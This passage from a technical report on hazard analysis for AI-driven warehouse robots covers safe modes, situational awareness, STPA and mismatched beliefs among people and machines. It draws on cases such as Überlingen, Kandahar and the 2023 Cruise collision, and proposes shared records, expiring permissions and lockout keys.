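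Recovery routines can also make things worse. In one set of 66 failures, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that 33 included a moment when a fixed routine would have had at least an even chance of rescuing the task, compared with 14 if the robot carried on. With a controller whose movements they had deliberately disturbed, the same routine reduced the number of rescuable failures, by the same measure, from 50 to 43 out of 51. With a stronger disturbance, it reduced the number from 51 to 41 out of 87. A company therefore has to test a response with the robot that will use it.

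*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature. It also distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from results in particular tests. Most of the results above come from particular tests, so they show that a method worked in certain scenes but don't establish a failure rate for a warehouse.

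### A safe mode needs its own hazard analysis

Harel's safe mode allows only conservative actions, but designers have to decide in advance which actions are conservative, and that depends on the situation. Christensen and colleagues' vessel holds its position by default if the language model times out or gives an invalid answer. This is sensible near a moored boat, but near a fire it could keep the vessel in danger until the operator takes over.

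Like the supervisor's other commands, the command to enter safe mode can be unsafe in four ways:

- **Not given:** A strip of plastic covers the camera so gradually that no single image looks unusual, and the robot continues at full speed.
- **Given:** Smoke from a fire makes every robot's camera images unlike the training data. All the robots stop at once, some of them across escape routes.
- **Given at the wrong time:** A robot stops while passing through a fire door, and the door cannot close.
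- **Ended too soon:** The loose plastic moves out of the camera's view and the images look normal again. The robot speeds up with plastic around its wheel.

Smoke is an especially important case because it affects the whole fleet. Stopping in smoke may be safest for a single robot, but with 40 robots, the designer should probably require each one to move clear of marked exits and doors before it stops, unless something is within braking distance. The building's fire alarm could also send the fleet a separate command while the robots can still navigate. The company could prevent early restarts by requiring a person to inspect any robot that entered safe mode for an unexplained reason.

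These rules also rely on foresight. Analysts cannot list every situation that might trigger the safe mode, but they can list the places where a robot might stop and, for each place, identify what the stopped robot could block. This is a much smaller task because the building has a limited number of doors, exits and crossings.

### Spare capacity and human improvisation

People can often deal with a situation that no procedure covers. A picker who saw the plastic wrap could stop the robot, cut the wrap away and warn the next shift. David Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch beyond its usual limits when something unexpected happens. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse once events exceed those limits.

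Responding to situations nobody analysed requires people with time to spare. Suppose one person handles requests from the robots, which arrive at random and take two minutes each on average. At 20 requests an hour, the person is busy two thirds of the time, and the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of about 4 minutes. At 27 requests an hour, about a third more, the person is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 18 minutes, more than four times as long. A manager who saw only the idle time might cut it as waste, and nobody would notice the loss until an unusual day.

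Besides requiring extra coordination and checking, resilience makes behaviour more variable and couples components more tightly, as Harel concedes. A robot with only normal running and an emergency stop has two changes of mode. With five modes it has 20, and engineers have to check that each is safe. If robots can take over work from a neighbour that has a problem, a fault in one aisle can overload the next. In Harel's design, components must confirm a change of scenario before normal work resumes, so one robot with a poor radio connection could delay the others.

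Designers cannot foresee and test every repair that people will improvise, but they can make sure that a robot never restarts while someone is working on it. A picker cutting plastic away from a robot's wheel, for example, may still have a hand beside it when the robot detects that the obstruction has gone. Once pressed, the stop button could cut power to the wheels until somebody releases it on the robot itself. Engineers can verify this constraint thoroughly, and it would protect the picker during repairs that nobody had planned.

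## How people and machines come to hold different pictures of one situation

Workers, managers and robots in a warehouse act on different information, and these differences can lead to an accident even if nobody is careless and nothing breaks. For example, a robot may restart while a picker is still working on its wheel, and both may be responding correctly to the information they have.

### Situational awareness and the process model

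The engineer Mica Endsley published the best-known theory of situational awareness in 1995. The theory divides awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A picker might perceive a robot 8 m away, understand that it is heading for the station behind her, and project that it will reach her in four seconds.

STPA uses the process model to cover much of what Endsley describes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, an MIT thesis (Harrington, 2025), includes in the process model both the system's current state and its likely response to commands. Endsley's perception then corresponds to the feedback a controller receives and notices, understanding to the current state in the process model, and projection to what will happen next according to the model. The robot's rough equivalents are its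 scans, its world state and the paths it predicts.

Endsley distinguishes a person's mental model, which is their lasting knowledge of how a system works, from their awareness of the present moment. STPA's process model contains both, so it can be wrong in two different ways. One operator may know exactly how robots behave when they lose track of their position but have no sign that robot 14 has lost track of its own. A better display would help this operator. Another may see the warning but not know what it means, and would need training.

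In a control structure, an arrow from a screen to an operator shows only that information is available. Programmers can make software use every value it receives, as Harrington points out, but people attend to some information and miss the rest.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong about each other

An actor's picture of the world can be wrong, regardless of what other actors believe. This happens, for example, when a robot's network classifies a person in a yellow vest as some other object.

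Two actors can also disagree. If the operator closes an aisle for repairs but the message never reaches the robot, the robot's map will still show the aisle as open. Comparing the map with the operator's record would reveal this error, but comparison can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. At Moerdijk, for example, designers and operators both believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

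A subtler error is to misjudge what another actor believes or will do. For example, a picker and a robot may approach the same crossing, each with an accurate record of where the other is. The picker walks on because the robot usually gives way. The robot's path planner predicts that the picker will stop, as most people do, so the robot keeps its speed and then has to brake hard. Comparing their information about positions would not reveal the error, because that information agrees. A light that projects the robot's planned path onto the floor might help by signalling its intention.

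An error in a robot's world state can make a person's beliefs about the robot false. For example, a picker in a yellow vest may assume that the robot has detected her when it has not.

### Compatible pictures

In their theory of distributed situation awareness, first set out in 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues argued against correcting such differences by giving everyone the same complete picture. In their view, awareness is spread across a whole system, including its equipment. People with different jobs need different information about the same event, so their pictures have to be compatible but not identical. The picker needs to know whether the robot will stop, the operator which aisles are blocked, and the technician how worn the brakes are. If all three received all of this information, each would have trouble finding the part they need.

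Endsley has replied that she never asked for identical pictures, because team members need to share only the information their jobs have in common. She also doubts that equipment can have awareness. The dispute matters less for hazard analysis than for psychology, because STPA assigns a process model to both people and software. Under either theory, analysts have to decide which facts must match in the models of each pair of actors. For the robot and a technician, these would include who is controlling the robot and whether it may move.

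### Überlingen, 2002

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs almost second by second the collision over Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were on crossing routes at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a late arrival towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, and he first acted on the conflict 43 seconds before the collision.

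| Seconds before the collision | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly, expecting this to resolve the conflict | Has been discussing an aircraft on the TCAS display; begins to descend | Knows from TCAS that another aircraft is near |
| 36 | Cannot know that TCAS has issued instructions | Hears "climb" from TCAS; the pilot in command says the controller is guiding them down | Hears "descend" from TCAS and complies |
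| 29 | Repeats the instruction; believes the Boeing is still at 36,000 feet | Confirms the descent; the navigator says the other aircraft will pass beneath them | Is descending |
| 13 | Has seen the Tupolev start down and believes the danger is over; turns to the late arrival | Is still descending | Reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not take in because another call overlaps it |

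The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have worked alone. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Switzerland noted in a comment attached to the report that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

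The Tupolev's crew knew that their two instructions conflicted, but the rules did not make clear which to follow. BFU found the regulations and manuals on TCAS incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. The controller did not know about the conflict, and the crew reinforced his false picture when they confirmed the descent without mentioning the instruction to climb. Repeating a command back shows that it was received, but not that both sides understand the situation in the same way.

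The controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubts that he could have found an instruction certain to prevent the accident even if he had noticed the descent then.

People on the ground also held different pictures of the situation. Technicians' work on the radar system that night had disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller did not know it was off. A technical expert in the room was ready to support him if asked, but nobody had told the controller, who took the expert for another technician. The control centre in Karlsruhe rang three times in the last 48 seconds. BFU thinks the controller very probably ignored the phone because nobody had reported that it was working again.

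### Kandahar, 2001

Mode confusion occurs when a device is in one mode and its user acts as though it were in another. Harel gives the example of an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, who was using a GPS receiver to direct a bomber to a Taliban position. When he replaced the battery, the receiver reset to navigation mode, with its own coordinates in place of the target's. Vernon Loeb reported in the Washington Post in March 2002 that the controller did not know the receiver would do this. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

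| When | Air controller | GPS receiver | Bomber crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the battery change | Believes the coordinates are the target's, correctly | Holds the target's position | Waits for a target |
| After the battery change | Still believes they are the target's | Holds its own position | Waits for a target |
| When he passes them on | Believes he is naming the Taliban position | Displays its own position | Believes the coordinates are the Taliban position |

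The controller and the bomber crew had the same coordinates, so reading them back would have confirmed the wrong ones. The mismatch was between a person and a device, and the display gave no sign of it because the coordinates looked normal.

Harel objects to calling such events mode errors because the term implies that the operator is responsible for keeping the device in the right mode. He calls them "scenario confusion", a failure of coordination that the design allowed, in which parts of a system follow different scenarios and each behaves correctly by its own. This description seems fair for Kandahar, where the designers could have foreseen a battery change. Harel proposes representing the current task explicitly and checking each component against it, but simpler changes could have made a handheld receiver much safer. The receiver could have left the target field blank after a restart,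 or warned its user when the target was at the receiver's own position.

In a warehouse, a software default could leave an operator with the wrong idea of a robot's speed limit. Suppose the supervisor has limited a robot to 0.5 m/s because its scanner is dusty. A technician changes the battery, and the robot restarts in normal mode with a limit of 2.0 m/s. If the operator's display stores the limit separately, it will still show 0.5 m/s.

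### The Cruise collision, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her too. The vehicle stopped, then dragged her about 6 m underneath it while pulling over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

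| When | Who | Belief or stored value | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the impact | The vehicle's software | This was a side impact, after which the vehicle should pull over | The woman was in front of the vehicle and then under it |
| Shortly afterwards | Remote staff | The vehicle had hit a pedestrian and stopped; their short video ended there | The vehicle had moved again and dragged her |
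| 3 October | Managers | Playing the full video would tell regulators what they needed to know | A poor connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it |
| 3 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The vehicle had stopped after the impact, which is all the department says it saw | More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging |

The vehicle's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and followed its rule to pull over, which caused a second injury. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump, because a stationary car can cause another collision. The remote staff had a correct but incomplete picture. They could not easily tell that it was incomplete, because a video that ends when the vehicle stops appears to show the whole event.

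Cruise had the information by the next morning. The employees who met regulators relied on the video and did not describe the dragging, even if the regulators might not have seen it. The department says it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

Misunderstanding may not fully explain what happened. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. But Cruise was paying the firm, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Analysts who look only for missing or delayed feedback would overlook the possibility of deliberate deception. Harrington's model of a human controller includes the person's current goal, because people with different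 goals respond differently to the same information. For example, a manager who wants to keep a permit may withhold facts that a regulator needs.

### What AI that changes in operation adds

TCAS and the GPS receiver followed fixed rules that their users could have learned. An update to an AI component can immediately make what users know out of date. Suppose pickers have learned that a robot waits about three seconds after they step away. A retrained network that gives higher confidence scores could cut the wait to one second, and pickers would not find this out from an accurate release note about detection rates.

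Testing an update on a few robots adds another difficulty. In the change control plan described earlier, four robots use the new network for a week. If the other 36 keep the old one and all 40 look the same, a picker cannot tell which behaviour to expect from a given robot. A coloured marker on the four robots would warn people, but some might then be more careful near those robots, making the trial less representative.

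Confidence scores can also mislead an operator who has learned to trust them. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. After the lamps change, it still reports 95% but is right only 80% of the time. The operator expects one error in 20 and gets one in five. An operator who checks only cases with confidence below 90% will not check any of these. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that many AI systems lack methods for quantifying uncertainty, which makes decisions harder for whoever receives their output.

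Machines also act faster than people can revise their picture. If an operator needs five seconds to read a warning, understand it and choose a response, the robot processes 150 scans in that time and may travel 10 m, so the response may suit a place the robot has already left. Slowing down the display would make it easier to follow, but the information would be older. Slowing down the robot while the operator decides avoids this problem.

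### Looking for disagreement in one controller's process model

STPA's fourth step already includes a search for wrong process models. An ordinary control structure for Überlingen would have shown no direct feedback from TCAS to the controller. That information could reach the controller only through a radio call from a crew under pressure, on a frequency other aircraft were using.

Harrington adds templates to help engineers who have no training in human factors. A template might describe a controller who knows that an action is necessary but wrongly believes that a colleague has already taken it. In the warehouse, this could be an operator who leaves an aisle open because the shift supervisor was going to close it. In another template, the error is the opposite, and two people each take an action that is unsafe if repeated. Others cover commands that the sender and recipient understand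 differently.

The thesis demonstrates the templates on the American system for overseeing the safety of over-the-counter laboratory tests. This shows that the templates can be applied to managers and regulators as well as operators, but not how much they would help an engineer who did not design them. The templates also start from a single unsafe control action, but at Überlingen "descend" was a sensible instruction for either aircraft alone and became dangerous because both received it.

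### Unsafe combinations of commands

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extend STPA to controllers that work as a team. In their control structure, each controller has a model of its collaborators as well as of the process it controls. An analyst can therefore ask what an air traffic controller expects TCAS to do, as well as where the controller thinks each aircraft is. The paper defines nine patterns of collaboration, including shared authority, transfer of authority and "cognitive alignment", which concerns whether the controllers' models are compatible.

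Analysts then look for unsafe combinations of commands. Two controllers that can each give or withhold two commands produce 2⁴, or 16, combinations. In one, the air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend and TCAS tells the Boeing to descend. Analysts also consider the order in which commands start and end, which matters when one actor hands over to another.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers with four commands each have 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that manages this growth and automates part of the work, but people still have to judge the contexts in which each combination is dangerous.

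In the 2024 MIT thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Any second analysis might find something new, so this does not show how much the extension contributed. The method would also have added little at Kandahar, where the problem was not a combination of commands, so somebody would still have had to ask what happens to the target's coordinates when the battery runs out.

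### Simulating a handover in a quarry

Some disagreements last only while a message is in transit, which makes them hard to find in a diagram that doesn't show time. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat tried to find them by simulation in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (2019). Their example was a Volvo research project with eight driverless haulers in a quarry. A central server normally controls the haulers, but a person can take over any one of them with a remote control.

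The researchers first applied ordinary STPA to the handover of one hauler and found 15 unsafe control actions. They then modelled the hauler, the remote control and the server each as a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for states and markers move between the circles when an event occurs. They connected the three nets and varied the delays between them.

The simulation added one critical situation, in which the server and the hauler disagree about who is in control. It could arise as follows:

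1. The remote operator hands the hauler back to the server by mistake.
2. The server sends the hauler a command to switch to automatic mode.
3. The operator notices the mistake and immediately asks for control again.
4. The server sends a second command, to switch back to remote control, while the hauler may still be processing the first.
5. Depending on how the hauler handles the two commands, it can end up in the wrong mode.

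In the simulation, the hauler was in both modes at once. Baumgart and colleagues say this could not happen in reality, but it led them to the underlying problem. Designers could address the problem by making the hauler confirm each mode change before the server accepts another request.

A careful team could have found the problem using STPA. Analysts using the method ask when a command would be unsafe if it came late or out of order, and delayed feedback is a standard cause of a wrong process model. Baumgart and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that STPA cannot find such situations because it considers one command at a time. Baumgart and Punnekkat repeat this conclusion as practical guidance in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*. The simulation's advantage is that it can try many delays without anybody having to think of the right one.

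The method has limits. Baumgart and colleagues had to make adjustments to connect the separate nets, and found it hard to show that the result was correct. Their example has one hauler with two modes. If the hauler, the remote control, the server and the site operator's display each recorded one of two values for who is in control, there would be 16 combinations, and all four records would agree in only two of them. Eight haulers would have more than four billion combinations. Many disagreements during a handover are harmless, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

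The net also has no state for what the operator holding the remote control believes. It can show a mismatch between the server and the hauler, but not that an operator has picked up the remote for the wrong hauler.

### Questions for each exchange between a person and an AI system

Larwood and colleagues start with the exchanges between a person and an AI system. They draw each side's activity as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then mark every point where information passes from one cycle to the other. At each point, analysts ask whether the person will use the output as the designer intended. They also ask six questions about the machine: how accurate it is, whether it is biased, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, how it reports uncertainty, and how it performs near the edge of its operational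 design domain (ODD).

Larwood and colleagues give an invented example of an AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, a controller may stop reading it or accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest training and watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. If the recommendation changes too often, designers can require a larger change in the data before it is updated.

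This is the only one of the four approaches that directly covers properties typical of AI. It is also the least tested, since Larwood and colleagues apply it only to the invented system. They offer no fixed method for tracing how a failure spreads. Their example has one person and one AI system, so it would not reveal conflicting instructions from two sources.

Their questions also leave out time. They observe that human and machine cycles can run at very different speeds, but they leave time-dependency for a later version. Analysts could already ask how old the information is when it reaches the person and how long the person then has to act. At Überlingen, the Boeing's descent could have appeared on the controller's screen 16 seconds after TCAS ordered it, which left him 20 seconds to act.

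## Keeping the actors' pictures consistent during operation

Hazard analysts can predict that a technician and a robot may disagree about whether the robot is free to move, but not when it will happen. To catch a disagreement before it hurts someone, the system has to compare the actors' beliefs while it operates. Designers can set this up in four steps:

1. Choose the few facts on which the actors must agree.
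2. Make each actor's belief about those facts observable.
3. Have software compare the beliefs.
4. Restrict what the system may do until somebody has resolved any mismatch.

For the warehouse robot, most of the danger from inconsistent pictures probably involves four facts: its mode, its task, who has control of it, and who is in the area.

One way to choose the facts is to ask the people who do the work how serious an error in each would be. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India. Based on the answers, they gave an aircraft's callsign, runway and altitude a weight of 1.0, its speed 0.4, and the name of the control unit it should contact 0.2.

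Software that compares the actors' beliefs should also require an exact match on every critical fact, because a score that adds up matching items can stay high when a critical one is wrong. Chang and colleagues scored how well language models understood controllers' instructions. A model that read "descend flight level 240" as 250 still scored 0.68 out of 1 when the weighted correct items were added, but 0.02 when the items were multiplied. Multiplicative scores agreed better with controllers' own ratings. In a warehouse, "robot 14, aisle 6, on hold" and "robot 41, aisle 6, on hold" agree on two items out of three, but a technician who relied on the wrong one could be kneeling beside a robot that is about to move.

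### Harel's shared record

Harel proposes a single explicit record of the scenario the system is in, which he calls the canonical scenario representation. It leaves out most of the system's state, keeping only what the participants need to coordinate. Each scenario also determines which modes each participant may be in. In a scenario called "repair of robot 14", for example, the robot would have to be on hold, the fleet software could not give it work, and other robots would have to plan routes around it. Software would block any command that did not fit the scenario.

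Changes of scenario are the most dangerous moments, because participants may switch at different times. Harel's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, in which rapid changes left the software, the hardware and the operator's intention mismatched. Harel proposes that the system enter a safe mode during a change, send the new scenario to all participants and resume normal operation only after they have confirmed it. If a mismatch appears later, normal operation stops again until it is resolved.

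This is still an architectural proposal, and Harel says it needs formal definition and empirical validation. His evidence is a list of past accidents that he interprets as mismatches. The list shows that mismatches can be deadly, but not that a shared record would have prevented them.

### A robot restarts beside a technician

Suppose a technician is changing robot 14's battery and cutting plastic wrap from its wheel. The robot's motion controller, the runtime supervisor, the operator and the technician each have a picture of the robot's mode. If the possible modes are normal, slow and hold, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations of these four pictures, and all four agree in only 3 of them.

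The other 78 combinations are not equally serious. In 18 of them, the technician is in danger because she believes the robot is on hold while it is in normal or slow mode (2 actual modes × 3 possible beliefs for the supervisor × 3 for the operator). If the robot is on hold and she believes it is in normal mode, the company only loses time.

Without a consistency check, the repair could go as follows.

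| Event | Robot | Supervisor | Operator | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator commands a hold and the robot acknowledges it | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| The technician takes out the battery | No power | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| She fits a new one and the robot starts in its default mode | Normal | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| The fleet software sends the next task | Normal, moving | Hold | Hold | Hold |

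Three of the four actors agree at the end, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. A design that uses the shared record could handle the same repair differently:

1. After any loss of power, the robot starts on hold and asks the supervisor for the current scenario.
2. The supervisor replies "repair of robot 14, technician in control", and the robot acknowledges this and stays on hold.
3. The technician finishes and turns a key on the robot, which shows that she no longer relies on the hold.
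4. The operator confirms the end of the repair, and the supervisor changes the record.
5. The supervisor puts the robot in slow mode. The robot acknowledges the command, sounds a tone and waits a few seconds before moving.

Much of the protection comes from the default in step 1. If the robot instead started in normal mode and only reported this to the supervisor, the check would find the mismatch, but the robot might already be moving by then.

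The key works like lockout, a long-established factory rule that each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch. Two technicians working on one robot would each need a key. Otherwise, the one who finished first could release the robot while the other still had a hand beside the wheel.

### Milliseconds for machines, seconds for people

In Negri's framework, the receiver of a safety command must acknowledge it within 10 milliseconds, or the sender repeats it up to three times. Every command is supposed to arrive within 50 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2.0 m/s travels 0.1 m. These figures are targets, and no radio link can guarantee them. If each attempt failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail for one command in 10,000, but a burst of interference lasting 40 milliseconds could block all four.

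Sending more messages doesn't remove the problem. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree, because the last message may always have been lost (the two generals' problem). A safer design therefore works even if a stop command is lost. The supervisor could send the robot permission to move for 200 milliseconds and keep renewing it. To stop the robot, it would send the stop command and let the permission lapse. Even if interference blocked the command, the robot would travel at most another 0.4 m before it started braking.

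People need much longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews studies of drivers taking over from an automated car. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average time to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In that time, the robot travels 5.4 m at full speed, 54 times as far as in 50 milliseconds. A design based on the average would also fail the long tail of slower people.

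A driver can start to steer before understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a finding that drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. In the tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars gave far less, asking the driver to take over about half a second before leaving their lane. These times are only a rough guide for a warehouse operator, who may be looking at a different robot when the request comes.

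A design rule in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* compares the time a person needs with the time available, which is the distance to the hazard minus a safety distance, divided by speed. If the robot is 10 m from a person and must stay 1 m away, the time available is:

(10 − 1) / 2.0 = 4.5 seconds

That would be enough for an average driver but not for a slow one. If the time is too short, the machine has to act by itself. The robot can also gain time by slowing down first, since at 0.5 m/s the same distance gives 18 seconds. But Liang and colleagues note that people may take very early requests for false alarms.

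Many developers nevertheless rely on people to deal with problems. In a survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), the most common response to a violation was notifying a human operator (30%). Checking that a command had its intended effect, which would reveal a robot in the wrong mode, was less common (16%). Only 34 developers answered the question about monitoring.

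### Beliefs that expire

An actor's belief can become false a moment after it is formed. Each entry in the shared record therefore needs the time of the observation it is based on and a rule for when the entry expires. The values below are illustrative.

| Fact | How actors show their belief | When it expires | What happens during a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Robot's report; a lamp on the robot; the operator's screen | Permission to move: 200 ms. Hold: never | The robot takes the more restrictive mode |
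| Task | Robot and fleet software exchange the task's number | When the task ends | The robot accepts no new task |
| Who has control | A key on the robot | When that person gives up control | Nobody can start the robot |
| Who is in the area | Scanners, ceiling cameras, pickers' badges | 1 second | Limit of 0.5 m/s |

The limit for people in the area is short because a person can walk 1.5 m in a second. With the baseline design's periodic logs, nearly everything the operator believes about a robot's position would be out of date.

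Permissions should expire, but prohibitions should not. If a hold on a robot lapsed after ten minutes, the robot could start moving while a technician was still making a repair.

Timestamps also depend on clocks, which can be wrong after a battery change. If robot 14's clock restarted five minutes slow, a permission sent five minutes earlier would look new. The supervisor can prevent this by giving the robot a new session number at each restart and having it reject messages with an old number.

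### Confirmations that carry content

A robot's acknowledgement shows that a message arrived, but a person can receive a message without understanding it. Medical teams learn closed-loop communication for this reason. As *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* explains, the sender asks a named person to do something, that person acknowledges the request aloud, and the sender confirms hearing the reply. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* compares closed-loop communication with a messaging app, whose symbols show whether a message was sent, received or seen, but not whether the reader understood it.

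People take shortcuts with the procedure. According to *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, closed-loop communication made up a small part of what trauma teams said, and a smaller part in real emergencies than in simulated ones. Most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK". An OK button on a warehouse screen would be no better. Having the technician scan the robot's label would be more informative, because the scan would show that she was standing beside robot 41.

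Software can check whether people read instructions back correctly. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a small classifier with a language model to compare pilots' read-backs with controllers' instructions. The system classified 91% of 1,140 message pairs correctly. It also recognised about 91% of the 268 read-backs with an important item wrong, compared with 72% for the classifier alone. The researchers created these errors by altering correct read-backs, because real errors are hard to collect. They also used transcripts by trained controllers, so speech-recognition mistakes could make the results worse in practice.

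A correct read-back can still hide a misunderstanding, as at Überlingen and Kandahar. Deng and colleagues mention the 2024 runway collision at Haneda in Japan, which happened after a crew mistook their aircraft's place in the departure order for permission to enter the runway.

Designers also have to decide what the system should do when an operator doesn't answer a question. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a cockpit system that asks the pilot to agree or disagree that a sensor is unreliable. Formal analysis found a case in which the pilot didn't answer and the system kept using the unreliable sensor, although a reliable one was available. The designers needed a safe default for this case, such as switching to the reliable sensor and telling the pilot.

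### Showing what the AI takes the situation to be

People can correct an error in a machine's picture of the situation only if they can see the error. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode, the system's goal in that mode, and what would make the system change mode. The warehouse robot could also light a lamp on the side where its network has detected a person. A picker in a yellow vest could then tell that the robot had not detected her, but only if she noticed that the lamp on her side was off.

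An experiment with 30 people suggests that better displays have limited effects. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* by Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), participants walked between tables in a cluttered room while a robot dog searched ahead of them. Half saw the robot's position and path overlaid on the room through augmented reality glasses, and half saw the same information on a phone. The researchers stopped the task three times, blanked the view and asked questions.

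At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with the overlay knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The overlay gave no significant advantage in understanding the robot's movements, predicting them, or noticing other things such as a toy car crossing the path. Eye tracking showed that people with the overlay looked less at the map but spent the time they saved looking at the graphics instead of the room, which may explain this result. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

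More communication may not be enough either. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025) reports an experiment in which all-human teams outperformed teams with an AI member (F(1,20) = 23.3, P = 0.0001), though the difference was not significant on easy tasks. The communication protocol did not significantly affect the performance of either kind of team (P = 0.97 for the mixed teams). A company should therefore test whether a new display or message changes what people know and do, not just whether they like it.

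### Estimating what a person has noticed

A robot can try to infer what a passing picker believes from her behaviour, since she does not report it. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot keeps one map of the objects it has detected and another of what the person probably knows. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable across a room. It then works out which objects were in their view and updates the second map. If it loses sight of them, it fills in a likely path.

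In a simulated house whose contents had been moved around, the estimates differed from the simulated person's beliefs by an average of about 0.36 m per object. This figure is weak evidence about real workers, because the simulated person noticed everything in view. Kolb and colleagues point out that nobody has yet collected the data on people's awareness needed to correct this assumption. Their error measure also treats objects of the same class as interchangeable, so in a warehouse with 40 identical robots, it would not count confusing robot 14 with robot 41 as an error unless each robot had its own class.

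The robot also used a language model to decide which moved objects to mention to the person. In the version that Kolb and colleagues prefer, 77% of notifications were correct, but 59% of the relevant objects were missed. They reason that people at home would rather get too few suggestions than wrong ones. They also suggest using the method to warn industrial workers of unnoticed hazards, where omissions matter much more. Another version would be a better starting point for that purpose, because it missed 14% of the relevant objects, although only 56% of its notifications were correct.

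For now, a robot should use such estimates only to become more cautious. If a picker has probably not seen the robot, the robot can slow down or sound a tone. Even if she probably has, it should keep to the normal speed limits, because she may have been looking straight at it while thinking about something else.

### Agreement is not truth

The actors' pictures can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the pictures held by robot 14, the supervisor, the operator and the technician all show the robot on hold, but the switch that cuts power to the wheels has stuck. Comparing the four pictures would not reveal the fault. A comparison would also miss the robot's perception network's errors about people in the aisle if the supervisor and the operator's screen copy their information from that network.

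Independent sensing can reveal when a belief that all the actors share is wrong. A voltage sensor on the wheel motors can show whether the power is really off, and the technician can try to start the robot before putting a hand near the wheel. A ceiling camera with different software may detect someone the robot has missed. If an independent measurement contradicts a shared belief, the system should treat this as a mismatch and restrict the robot. As with monitors, independent sensing helps only where the sensors' errors differ.

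A person's agreement with an AI system may not be independent either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "false convergence", in which people accept a wrong conclusion too early because the AI's output is fluent and confident. If a screen shows aisle 6 as clear and prompts the operator to confirm, the operator may do so without looking at the camera image. The system could prompt the operator to enter what they see before it shows its own answer. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for important decisions, such as restarting a robot after a repair.

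### What a shared record costs

A single record can fail for everyone at once. If its server breaks down, the robots' permissions expire and the whole fleet stops. The company could keep three copies on separate machines and accept a change once two of them have stored it. This would protect against the loss of one machine, but not against an operator who enters 41 instead of 14, because all the copies would contain the same mistake. The technician's protection should therefore not depend on the record, and her key has to work without the network.

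Waiting for confirmations also takes time. Suppose each robot confirms a change within a second 99% of the time, independently of the others. If all 40 robots have to confirm, they will do so within a second only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), so about one change in three will be late. If only the four robots in the affected aisle have to confirm, about one change in 25 will be late.

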